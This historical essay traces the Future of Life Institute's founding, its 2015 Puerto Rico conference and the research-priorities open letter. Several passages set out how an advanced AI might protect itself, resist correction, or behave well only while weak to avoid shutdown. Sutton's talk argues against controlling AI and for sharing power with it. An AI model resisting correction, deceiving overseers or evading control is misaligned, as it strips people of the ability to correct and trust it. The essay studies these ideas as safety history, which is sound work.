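# The Future of Life Institute's founding, conferences and early AI safety grants, 2014 to 2017

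## What was the Future of Life Institute set up to do in 2014?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from new technology, above all artificial intelligence. Five volunteers started it in 2014. Over the next three years they held a closed conference on AI in Puerto Rico, published an open letter on research priorities, ran a grant competition funded mostly by Elon Musk, and published the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 short statements on AI.

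People claim that these events changed the minds of mainstream AI researchers, meaning people who publish in the field's main venues and had no earlier tie to a group worried about human extinction. They also claim that the events started the academic field of AI safety, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on avoiding serious harm from them. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, made a narrower version of the second claim when he told the podcast host Filan (2025) that FLI funded "the first technical AI safety research grants" in 2015. Judging these claims requires knowing the situation in 2014. A few small organisations already worked on the dangers of AI, and most AI researchers ignored them or thought them alarmist, though that opinion was beginning to change.

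### The founders and the launch

Max Tegmark was a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose interests had begun to shift from the history of the universe to the future of humanity. The Kurzweil Library's *Max Tegmark* (2013) describes a talk he gave that began with the cosmic background radiation and ended with what humanity must do to survive. On a tour for his book *Our Mathematical Universe*, he and his wife, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small California group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Tegmark asked the people there how he could help.

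Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student at Harvard. Her thesis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, was on interpretable models, which are statistical models whose workings a person can follow. She later joined the AI company DeepMind as a safety researcher. Tegmark told the founding story in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to the summary in SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, the institute began with him, his wife and Krakovna.

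Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, remembers it from another side. He told Filan that he, Tegmark and a few others had started to think about the long-term future and about what people could do to steer powerful technologies. He started the forecasting site Metaculus at about the same time, partly so that FLI would have better predictions to plan with. (It turned out to be of "surprisingly little" use to FLI, he said.)

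The fifth founder, Jaan Tallinn, had money and connections. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a conference biography, lists him as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, a former investor director of DeepMind, and a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. He and the donor Matt Wage provided FLI's seed funding. Although FLI wanted to influence AI research, only one of its five founders, the student Krakovna, was training as a machine learning researcher. The others were two physicists, a psychologist and Tallinn, a software entrepreneur.

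Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while the institute's *Our history* dates it to May, the month of the public launch. The five founders had probably agreed to form the group by March and counted the launch as its official beginning.

The institute held its launch event, titled "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", at 7 p.m. on Saturday 24 May 2014 in an MIT lecture hall. The actor and science broadcaster Alan Alda moderated. Tegmark (2014) listed the panellists and their topics in *FLI launch event @ MIT*. The Harvard geneticist George Church covered synthetic biology, and fellow Harvard genetics professor Ting Wu covered personal genetics. Andrew McAfee of MIT, co-author of a bestseller on automation, spoke on the wealth that new machines create and how unequally people share it. The physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek covered near-term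 AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn covered long-term AI.

So AI had two of the five places, or three if automation counts. The mission statement was broader and did not mention AI. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) gives it in full: FLI would support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", including ways for humanity to steer its own course as new technologies arrived. Aguirre recalled that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, then seemed decades away or, to some, centuries. He called the subject "pleasantly abstract". He dated FLI's concentration on AI at the expense of other technologies to the few years before 2025.

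The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a tiny organisation in 2014. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, it received $201,329 that year, all from contributions, spent $22,410 and ended the year with $178,919. It reported no salaries from 2014 through 2020.

The volunteers held brainstorming meetings that drew scientists and other interested people from the Boston area, and smaller groups took on particular projects. One early project was to improve Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk. A more ambitious one was to bring AI researchers together to write safety guidelines and make the subject respectable in their field. The advisory board mattered more than the budget for this second project. The board included Church, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Alda and the actor Morgan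 Freeman were also members, which puzzled some early supporters because FLI called it a scientific board. Krakovna explained that Freeman could advise on reaching the public. Tegmark already knew both actors.

### The argument about superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, had done most to make it a subject of academic study. Bostrom (2012), in *Human Extinction*, reasoned that if future generations matter in proportion to their numbers, lowering this kind of risk does more good than almost anything else a person could do. He thought it unlikely that any natural hazard would kill everyone within a century. The largest risks lay in technologies that people had yet to invent, and machine intelligence was one of his two examples,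 the other being molecular nanotechnology. (The premise about numbers is open to dispute. But someone who gives no weight to unborn generations still has a reason to care, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.)

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the fullest statement of the AI part of this worry. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good hypothesized in 1965. In his hypothesis, if designing AI systems is intellectual work, a good enough system could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and capability would climb very quickly.

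Bostrom set out the speed of such a climb as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", which is how hard the next improvement is to make:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

If human engineers do the design work, and their number and skill stay about the same, constant recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) gives steady progress. If the system does most of the design work itself, the effort grows in step with its intelligence, so each gain speeds up the next and growth becomes exponential. Growth is faster still if improvements also get easier to find. If they get harder in proportion to the intelligence already reached, progress is steady again. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about recalcitrance, which nobody had measured in 2014.

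Bostrom's argument that such a system could be dangerous depends on its goals as well as its speed. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have goals that people would recognise as good. He also held that many different goals give a system the same reasons to keep itself running, prevent changes to its goals and gather resources. A capable system with slightly wrong goals might therefore resist correction. It might also behave well while it was weak, to avoid being switched off, in which case good behaviour in testing would prove little.

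Value alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people actually want. This is difficult because people state their wishes incompletely. For example, a hospital manager who wants better care might reward a system for reducing recorded complaints on a ward, but the system can do just as well by making complaints difficult to record. If the system is weak, somebody notices and changes the reward, but Bostrom was concerned about a system that could stop them.

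### The organisations already at work

Three organisations had been working on these questions before FLI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the oldest, MIRI, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. By 2014 it concentrated on technical research into "Friendly AI", its name for AI with reliably good goals. FHI, founded in 2005, did broader academic work on the future of humanity. CSER was the newest, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists its launch under 2013. FLI saw itself as their sister organisation.

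MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI had divided the work among themselves. In its mid-2014 plan, MIRI left public outreach and strategy research to the other three. FLI meant to do less research and more outreach than FHI or CSER, using its volunteers and its access to Harvard and MIT scientists.

Some sympathisers disliked how neatly FLI fitted in with the older organisations. One reader of its first online announcement complained that FLI would promote their conclusions without testing them, and that four closely connected organisations ought to argue with each other more. The reader had a point, since Tallinn had co-founded two of the four. Krakovna replied by asking which questions they should be expected to disagree about. The reader then asked whether FLI would work with intelligent people who thought MIRI was wrong on important matters, a description that would have fitted most AI researchers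 at the time.

### What AI researchers thought

The best record of their opinion before 2014 comes from a panel that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including eminent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Manuela Veloso.

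The panel split into three groups. One covered the pace of AI and fears of losing control of it, another covered shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and the third covered ethics and law. After several months of calls and emails, they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another.

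Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on pace and control went further and proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The chairs also said the parallel with 1975 was limited, because the biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on their experiments, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers called somewhat disappointing.

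Still, the panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some of them also wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. These proposals resemble AI safety research, and they came five years before FLI existed. But the panel showed no sense of urgency, and Horvitz and Selman gave little of the reasoning behind its confidence. Its 25 senior members were picked by a society's president, so its views were not the result of a survey. The panel had an hour to present its findings that July at IJCAI (2009), the large international AI conference.

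In the slides of his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2008 and 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and that researchers found them "too alarmist". Five years later he saw a different attitude among "a good fraction" of the field, which he attributed mainly to technical progress. After half a century, machine perception had finally begun to work, and researchers could connect systems that saw and heard to the planning and reasoning methods they already had. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had succeeded after many researchers had given up on neural networks, and companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale new to the field. Selman had co-chaired the sceptical panel, but this was only his impression, with no count to support it. If he was right, opinion was already changing before FLI had done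 anything to influence it.

Early in 2014 Horvitz proposed a project of his own to Stanford University, a hundred-year study of AI's effects on society, and Stanford accepted in June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed eighteen topics for the study, including loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz asked what research would help people understand the danger of a superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and he wanted the answer even if it showed the fear to be groundless. He expected the harm from slow adoption of useful AI, in hospitals for instance, to continue to outweigh such concerns. He also worried that public anxiety could slow or stop valuable research.

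### The warnings of 2014

That anxiety grew over the year, and some of the people around FLI contributed to it. In May, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published an article in the British newspaper *The Independent* arguing that experts were not preparing seriously for superintelligent machines. Hawking and Russell were on FLI's advisory board, Tegmark was a co-founder, and Wilczek spoke at its launch that month. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

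Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That autumn, at MIT, he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* later included the phrase alongside Tegmark's own warnings.

Russell was an AI researcher, but Hawking and Musk were not, and to people in the field their warnings could look like a repeat of 2009, with outsiders raising the alarm. Selman wrote in his slides that more AI researchers now expected human-level AI but had no consensus on what to do about it. AI had no obvious precaution comparable to the containment biologists could use for dangerous experiments in 1975. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, since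 face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one, and he told his colleagues that this offered plenty of interesting research. FLI's volunteers were by then preparing to bring people like Selman and people like Bostrom together in Puerto Rico in the first week of January.

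## Who met in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and what did they do there?

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 to lunchtime on Monday 5 January. FLI made it public only after it ended. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to find research directions that would help people get the most good from AI while avoiding its pitfalls.

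### The organisers and the rules

Eleven people formed the scientific organising committee, and nine of them worked in AI. These included Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09. Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua was president of IJCAI, and Murray Shanahan was professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, which Google bought in January 2014. The other two members were Tegmark and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Nobody from MIRI, FHI or CSER sat on the committee. Their absence presumably helped with invitations, since a professor who would have ignored a letter from MIRI might well answer one from the president of IJCAI.

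Tallinn, FLI and CSER supplied the money and organisational support. Tallinn had introduced himself to DeepMind co-founder Hassabis after hearing him speak at a conference in 2011, and soon invested in the company, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015).

FLI did not admit journalists and announced that the meeting would follow the Chatham House rule, which normally allows people to repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter, since it promised that nobody's talk or remarks would be shared without permission. Thirteen of the 17 speakers later posted their slides, so there is good evidence of what most speakers argued but very little of how anyone responded.

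The programme had five sessions of three hours each. A typical session opened with a few twenty-minute talks, which took up less than half the time, and then turned into a panel discussion. On Saturday and Sunday, participants had from the end of lunch until a quarter past three for what the programme called "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". The small groups then had fifteen minutes to report back before the late-afternoon session.

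### Sutton and Russell on the long term

Four speakers gave overview talks on Saturday morning, one for each of the conference's themes. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington covered law and Brynjolfsson covered economics. Richard Sutton and Russell covered the two themes about advanced AI and disagreed about what people should do.

Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, had co-written the textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. He expected AI to reach human level. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he reasoned that people are biological machines, so scientists will eventually work out how they function and improve on the design. He put the chance of this at about 90%, with a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, and told researchers to allow for it in their career plans.

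His view of how it would happen came from the history of the field. In chess, in the board game Go, in language processing and in object recognition, researchers had first believed that human ideas about the problem were the key. Each time, general methods with a great deal of computation or data had won. Sutton extended the trend in Go programs and got a computer world champion in 2025. (DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, in March 2016, so this forecast from a steady trend was nine years too slow.)

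Sutton then criticized part of his audience, saying that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not forced, and he argued that a superintelligent slave would be a superintelligent adversary. He also argued that too many independent people would be building AI, with too much to gain, for anyone to forbid it or keep all of it under control. He advised people to lose their sense of entitlement, extend their empathy to AI systems, and build laws and institutions for sharing power with them.

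Russell spoke next. He accused his colleagues of never asking what would happen if they succeeded. He imagined an alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying with an out-of-office message. He agreed that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was close. But breakthroughs are hard to predict, and he thought a non-negligible chance of it in the medium term was reason enough to start work.

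Russell, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, described the danger as a system that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. Such a system would need neither malice nor a robot body, since an internet connection would give it enough influence. Like Bostrom, he expected it to protect itself and gather resources. He added that when a designer omits part of what people value, the best plan for the stated goal often pushes the omitted part to an extreme. FLI gave an example in an introductory text that the news agency Pressenza reposted. A passenger tells an obedient self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and arrives covered in vomit with helicopters in pursuit. The instruction left out comfort and the law, so the car sacrificed both for speed.

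Russell considered several remedies. One was to seal the system off or limit it to answering questions, but he doubted that a superintelligent question-answerer could work without an agent inside it directing its computations. Another was to have one superintelligent system check whether another's design was safe. That helps only if checking a decision-maker is easier than making decisions equally well, and he left open whether it is.

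Russell's own proposal was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and the program learns how to behave. In the inverse version, the program observes behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Russell wanted the system to begin with a wide range of guesses about what people value and to be averse to risk, so that it would avoid drastic actions that might be terrible under a guess it had not yet ruled out. He admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so a system that watches someone fail to give up smoking has to work out whether he wants to smoke. Values also differ between people and cultures. He was still fairly hopeful, because there is an enormous amount of evidence about human behaviour and because much weaker systems that work among people will need value alignment too.

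He also answered the objections he expected. He responded to the claim that superintelligence would never come by pointing out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that AI is a similar case. He answered the charge of being Luddites by saying that nobody wanted to stop AI research, and that safety should be part of AI as containment is part of fusion research. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reports that the audience laughed loudly when he mentioned the idea that only Luddites worry about AI.

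Sutton's objection to slavery does not fully apply to Russell's proposal, because a system with the same goals as people has no contrary will to overcome. Their real disagreement was over whether engineers could set a powerful system's goals in advance. Russell thought this was a hard research problem that might have a solution, while Sutton assumed that many AI systems would end up with goals of their own no matter what careful engineers did.

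### The four themes

The remaining four sessions each covered one theme, following questions that FLI was already asking elsewhere. An essay on the website Edge about the new institute's work listed three such questions: what happens to people if machines replace them in their jobs, when machines might outdo humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

The first topic, late on Saturday afternoon, was economics. The speakers were Andrew McAfee, who had been on FLI's launch panel, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford. The organisers asked them what people could do now to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting the harm to workers. Brynjolfsson joined the panel with two more economists, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Robin Hanson of George Mason University, and with Scott Phoenix,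 co-founder of the AI start-up Vicarious.

Sunday morning was about how and when human-level AI might come. The speakers were Hassabis, Phoenix's co-founder Dileep George, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel. The organisers asked everyone to hold questions about machines' goals or ethics until the afternoon. In *Working towards human-level intelligence*, George defined intelligence as the ability to model the world and to act on it. He argued that an "old brain" can act on the world without modelling it, and gave the example of dinosaurs, which did very well with walnut-sized brains. He put learning that trains a system to give a desired response to a stimulus in the same class. Hassabis posted no slides. Sutton and Rossi were on the morning's panel.

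The afternoon was about the intelligence explosion. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panelists were Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky of MIRI and Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay predicted a "technological singularity". In *The Road Ahead*, Bostrom presented forecasts from four groups of experts, which combined to a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He then distinguished the time until a system reaches human level from the takeoff, the time it takes to get from there to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, and a slow one decades or centuries. People could react to a slow takeoff as it happened, but would have to prepare for a fast one beforehand.

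Much of the rest of Bostrom's talk was about building AI safety into a profession. He wanted progress on controlling superintelligent systems, safety experts whom companies could hire, and AI projects worried enough to hire them. He asked for trust between AI developers and people working on safety. He thought research in the next two years would need institutions including FHI, MIRI, CSER and FLI, and possibly Berkeley and a group at MIT or Harvard. He also named DeepMind and Vicarious in industry. Most of these had people at the conference. Bostrom proposed a "Common Good Principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, though companies could still profit from work along the way.

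Selman gave his colleagues the technical reasons for taking the subject more seriously than the AAAI panel had in 2009. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but the available computing power and data had been several orders of magnitude too small. He expected that combining perception, learning and planning in one system would change the field. He also listed what AI still could not do. For example, computers in 2015 had trouble working out what "it" refers to when a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", while a person knows at once that it is the table.

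Tallinn described a lunch at which Hassabis had shown him a DeepMind program that had learned to play the arcade game *Breakout* very efficiently. Wired reported that Tallinn said he admired the achievement but also felt he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin", because the ability had appeared so suddenly. Musk posted no slides. The day ended with a banquet by the beach.

Monday morning's talks were on law and ethics. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement, Heather Roff Perkins of the University of Denver, who worked on the ethics of autonomous weapons, and David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The organisers gave them a problem about liability. If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 yearly deaths on American roads, the manufacturers would face 16,000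 lawsuits and get no thanks for the lives saved, because the families of the dead would know whom to sue, but the people saved would never find out. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, and the president of AAAI, Tom Dietterich, were also on the panel.

### Who came

The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) claims that the meeting "brought together the world's leading AI builders from academia and industry". The institute named 79 people in the caption of a group photograph and published 77 biographies in *The Future of AI* (2015). The two lists together contain 84 people. A press article quoted in ePanorama's *Stephen Hawking talking technology* gave the attendance as roughly 70 researchers.

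FLI gave no breakdown, but the biographies are full enough to sort people by their work at the time:

| Group | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at universities | 18 | Russell, Selman, Sutton, Rossi, Dietterich, Mitchell |
| AI researchers and founders in companies | 10 | Hassabis, Legg, George, Ilya Sutskever of Google |
| Existential-risk organisations (FLI, FHI, MIRI, CSER) | 21 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Tallinn, Tegmark |
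| Economics, law and ethics | 12 | Brynjolfsson, Hanson, Calo, Vladeck |
| Others, including investors, executives, writers and scientists from other fields | 23 | Musk, Vinge, the neuroscientist Christof Koch |

Some people could reasonably go in a different row. Hanson was also a research associate at FHI, and Richard Mallah, counted here as one of FLI's organisers, headed AI research at a software company. Moving such people would change a row's total by two or three.

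About a third of the participants were AI researchers or founders of AI companies, including senior figures such as the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI. The university group also included four students, and seven of the ten people from companies worked at Google or at DeepMind, which Google owned. None of the biographies is of someone then at Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu or IBM. Three of the leading figures in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, are on neither list, although Sutskever had been Hinton's student. Norvig and Horvitz are also missing from both lists, so they probably lent their names to the committee but did not attend. FLI's wording implied that the meeting covered the whole field's leadership, when "some of the world's leading AI researchers" would have been accurate.

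### The timeline poll

FLI polled the AI researchers at the conference on when they expected human-level AI. Most guessed that it would happen before 2060, according to the FLI text that Pressenza reposted. FLI's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the median answer as 2045 and adds that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

FLI did not publish the wording of the question or the number of people who answered, or explain how it decided who was an AI researcher. If it classified people roughly as the table above does, the median comes from at most 28 answers, or a few more if it counted the mathematicians from MIRI. It is also unclear whether people answered before or after hearing Bostrom present his forecasts.

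Those forecasts came from a better-documented survey, described in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One of the four groups they asked was the 88 participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whom they approached a year later. The groups' dates for an even chance of human-level AI ran from 2040 to 2050, so the Puerto Rico median fell in the middle of that range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who fly to a conference on the future of AI probably take the prospect more seriously than colleagues who decline, and a philosophy of AI conference attracts a similar crowd. The median also doesn't show how unsure each person was. Sutton's even-odds date was 2040, but he still gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would never arrive.

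### Did the format get sceptics and worriers talking?

Several of the organisers' choices could have made frank discussion easier. With no reporters in the room, researchers could admit to worrying about superintelligence, or call the worry silly, without being quoted in the press. The free afternoons gave people who would not have met at an ordinary AI conference time to talk. Including jobs and lawsuits on the same programme as the intelligence explosion gave researchers who cared only about near-term problems a reason to come. Russell, who was hard to dismiss as an outsider, was the first at the conference to make the case for long-term risk.

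Participants' own accounts partly support this. Sutton's remark about slavery shows that people did disagree openly, and he was willing to publish it afterwards. Selman told Wired that the acceleration in AI was "making it more urgent to look at this issue". Shanahan had just sat on the intelligence explosion panel, yet he told the same reporter that AI's more ordinary effects on society needed attention within the next few years. A few weeks later, in Wired's *AI Won’t End the World, But It Might Take Your Job* (2015), participants agreed that AI raised both short-term and long-term issues, and the complaint was that the long-term ones got all the press.

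However, none of them credited the beach or the closed doors. Selman cited progress in AI, which he had been watching for years. No published account describes what happened in the small groups. More importantly, the strongest sceptics seem to have stayed away or never been invited. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at Baidu and a member of the 2009 panel, was not there. At a conference in San Francisco soon afterwards, he called talk of superintelligence "a distraction" from serious issues and thought people should worry more about robot truck drivers. FLI later wrote that Ng did care about safety but expected advanced AI to take longer. If so, his view was fairly close to Shanahan's, and his attendance might have shown whether the format could persuade a real doubter.

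The participants agreed on an open letter about research priorities, which FLI circulated during the weekend. One invited participant recorded signing it in an entry on the Future of Humanity Institute's site (2015). Musk also signed it, and within two weeks he had promised $10 million for the research. Wired compared the meeting with the biologists' 1975 conference at Asilomar and judged that the biologists had produced a much more concrete result.

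## What did the 2015 open letter ask for, and what did signing it commit people to?

In the 2015 open letter, FLI asked for more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". Signatories agreed that this research was important and that it was time to start. They did not promise to do the research, pay for it or change how they built AI systems. The research priorities document, a much longer paper that accompanied the letter, gave examples of this research, from forecasting unemployment to keeping control of a superintelligence.

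### Drafting and release

The paper came first, written by Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, an FHI fellow who studied machine superintelligence. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) credits Janos Kramar, an FLI researcher, and Richard Mallah with major input to the first version. It also thanks 18 other people by name for their feedback, including the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI, and Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the 2009 panel. Others thanked include Hassabis of DeepMind, the economist Brynjolfsson, the lawyer Calo, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI.

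It is unclear how much of the paper had been written before the conference. An entry on the Future of Humanity Institute's site lists someone's role in Puerto Rico as "technical agenda author". This description fits Dewey and suggests that a draft was ready when people arrived. But Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described the priorities as a result of the conference. He directed CSER, which had helped to organise it. Both accounts could be right if participants spent the weekend commenting on a draft.

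FLI then wrote the letter based on the paper and gave it the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Tegmark was the contact for questions. AAAI's online record of the letter lists ten authors, but these are just the first ten names on the list of signatories.

FLI published the letter on 11 January 2015, about a week after the conference, and Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on the institute's site. More than 70 people had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Norvig and Horvitz, who do not seem to have been in Puerto Rico, so FLI must also have collected signatures from outside the conference.

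### The letter's argument

The letter is four paragraphs long and appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page. It begins with a short history of AI research. For about twenty years, researchers had concentrated on building intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. "Intelligence" here means only the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Methods from statistics and decision theory, together with more data and computing power, had produced successes in speech recognition, image classification, translation and driverless cars.

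The next claim is that once a technique is good enough to sell, even small improvements are worth a lot of money, so companies invest more in research, which leads to more improvements. For example, if a company earns $10 billion a year from software that matches adverts to readers, a 1% improvement is worth about $100 million a year, enough to pay for many researchers.

The signatories conclude from this that there is "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and that its effect on society will probably grow. The word "steadily" is cautious enough that people who thought an intelligence explosion was impossible and people who expected one in 2040 could both accept it.

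The letter then argues that because everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, magnifying that intelligence with AI could bring huge benefits. It describes the end of disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". It therefore recommends researching how to get these benefits while "avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter names no pitfalls, and the words "risk", "danger", "safety" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it.

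The letter's one recommendation is in its third paragraph. AI researchers had mostly worked on techniques that are neutral about their purpose. A route-finding program, for example, works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. The signatories wanted the field to expand to include research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

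That is harder than it sounds. Russell and colleagues use "robust" in the paper to mean that the benefits "are guaranteed", which is a much stronger demand than most engineers make of their products. The letter also leaves open who "we" are and what should happen when people want different things. A system for setting insurance prices could do exactly what the insurer wants and still harm its customers, so it could be robust without being beneficial. Such conflicts belong in the paper's section on law and ethics, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later research agenda, interprets as being about systems that act for several people at once.

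In the letter's final sentence, the signatories say they believe this research is "both important and timely" and that people can pursue concrete directions now. They agreed to nothing else, and the letter set no deadline, budget or rules.

FLI's later letters were far more specific. In July 2015 it published one on autonomous weapons, and WGBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) reported that the signatories wanted an international treaty to ban the weapons. In 2023 FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A researcher could break with the 2023 letter by continuing such a training run, but the first 2015 letter asked for nothing specific enough to break.

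### Jobs, law and the case for long-term work

Russell and colleagues divided their paper into short-term and long-term priorities and said their examples were not a complete list. The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science.

On economics, the authors ask which jobs machines will take over first, how wages will change, and whether the losses will fall unevenly by race, class and gender. They suggest studying groups that have lived without needing to work, such as aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar, to find out why some of them flourish. They also ask whether GDP per person would still be a sensible measure of welfare in a heavily automated economy.

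The legal part covers the problem from Puerto Rico about lawsuits against the makers of self-driving cars, along with privacy, professional ethics and autonomous weapons. On weapons, it lists two open questions, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and whether anyone could enforce one. It takes no position on a ban, though Russell was campaigning for one six months later.

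The long-term part is about systems that would learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that a "non-negligible" chance of such systems arriving is enough to justify a modest research budget early on, just as people insure their homes against fire even though a fire is unlikely. To show that confident dismissals have a poor record, they cite Rutherford, who called atomic power moonshine, and Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

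The comparison leaves out something important. An insurer pays after a fire, and the householder knows roughly how much. Research on a technology that doesn't exist yet may turn out to be useless when the technology arrives. So the value of the research depends on three quantities multiplied together:

expected benefit = chance of the danger × harm it would do × share of that harm the research prevents

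"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that the probability of superintelligence is not negligible, and few people doubt that its effects could be enormous. But the paper says little about whether early research would help, and a researcher could accept everything it says about Rutherford and still think that 2015 was too early to do anything useful. Its best answer is its list of research topics, many of which researchers could already work on.

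### Verification, validity, security and control

The computer science topics come under the same four headings in both parts of the paper. These headings cover ordinary engineering in the short-term part and much stranger problems in the long-term part.

**Verification** means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. The authors paraphrase it as "Did I build the system right?" Their best example is seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system), which computer scientists checked mathematically against a formal specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. This was possible because a kernel runs on a known machine. Verifying a self-driving car is harder because its designers only partly know the roads it will use, and it learns some of its behaviour from data.

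Learning theory does offer some guarantees for systems that learn, but they are weaker. A "probably approximately correct" bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook version, the learner chooses from a finite number H of possible rules, one of which is perfect, and it is enough to have

number of examples = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

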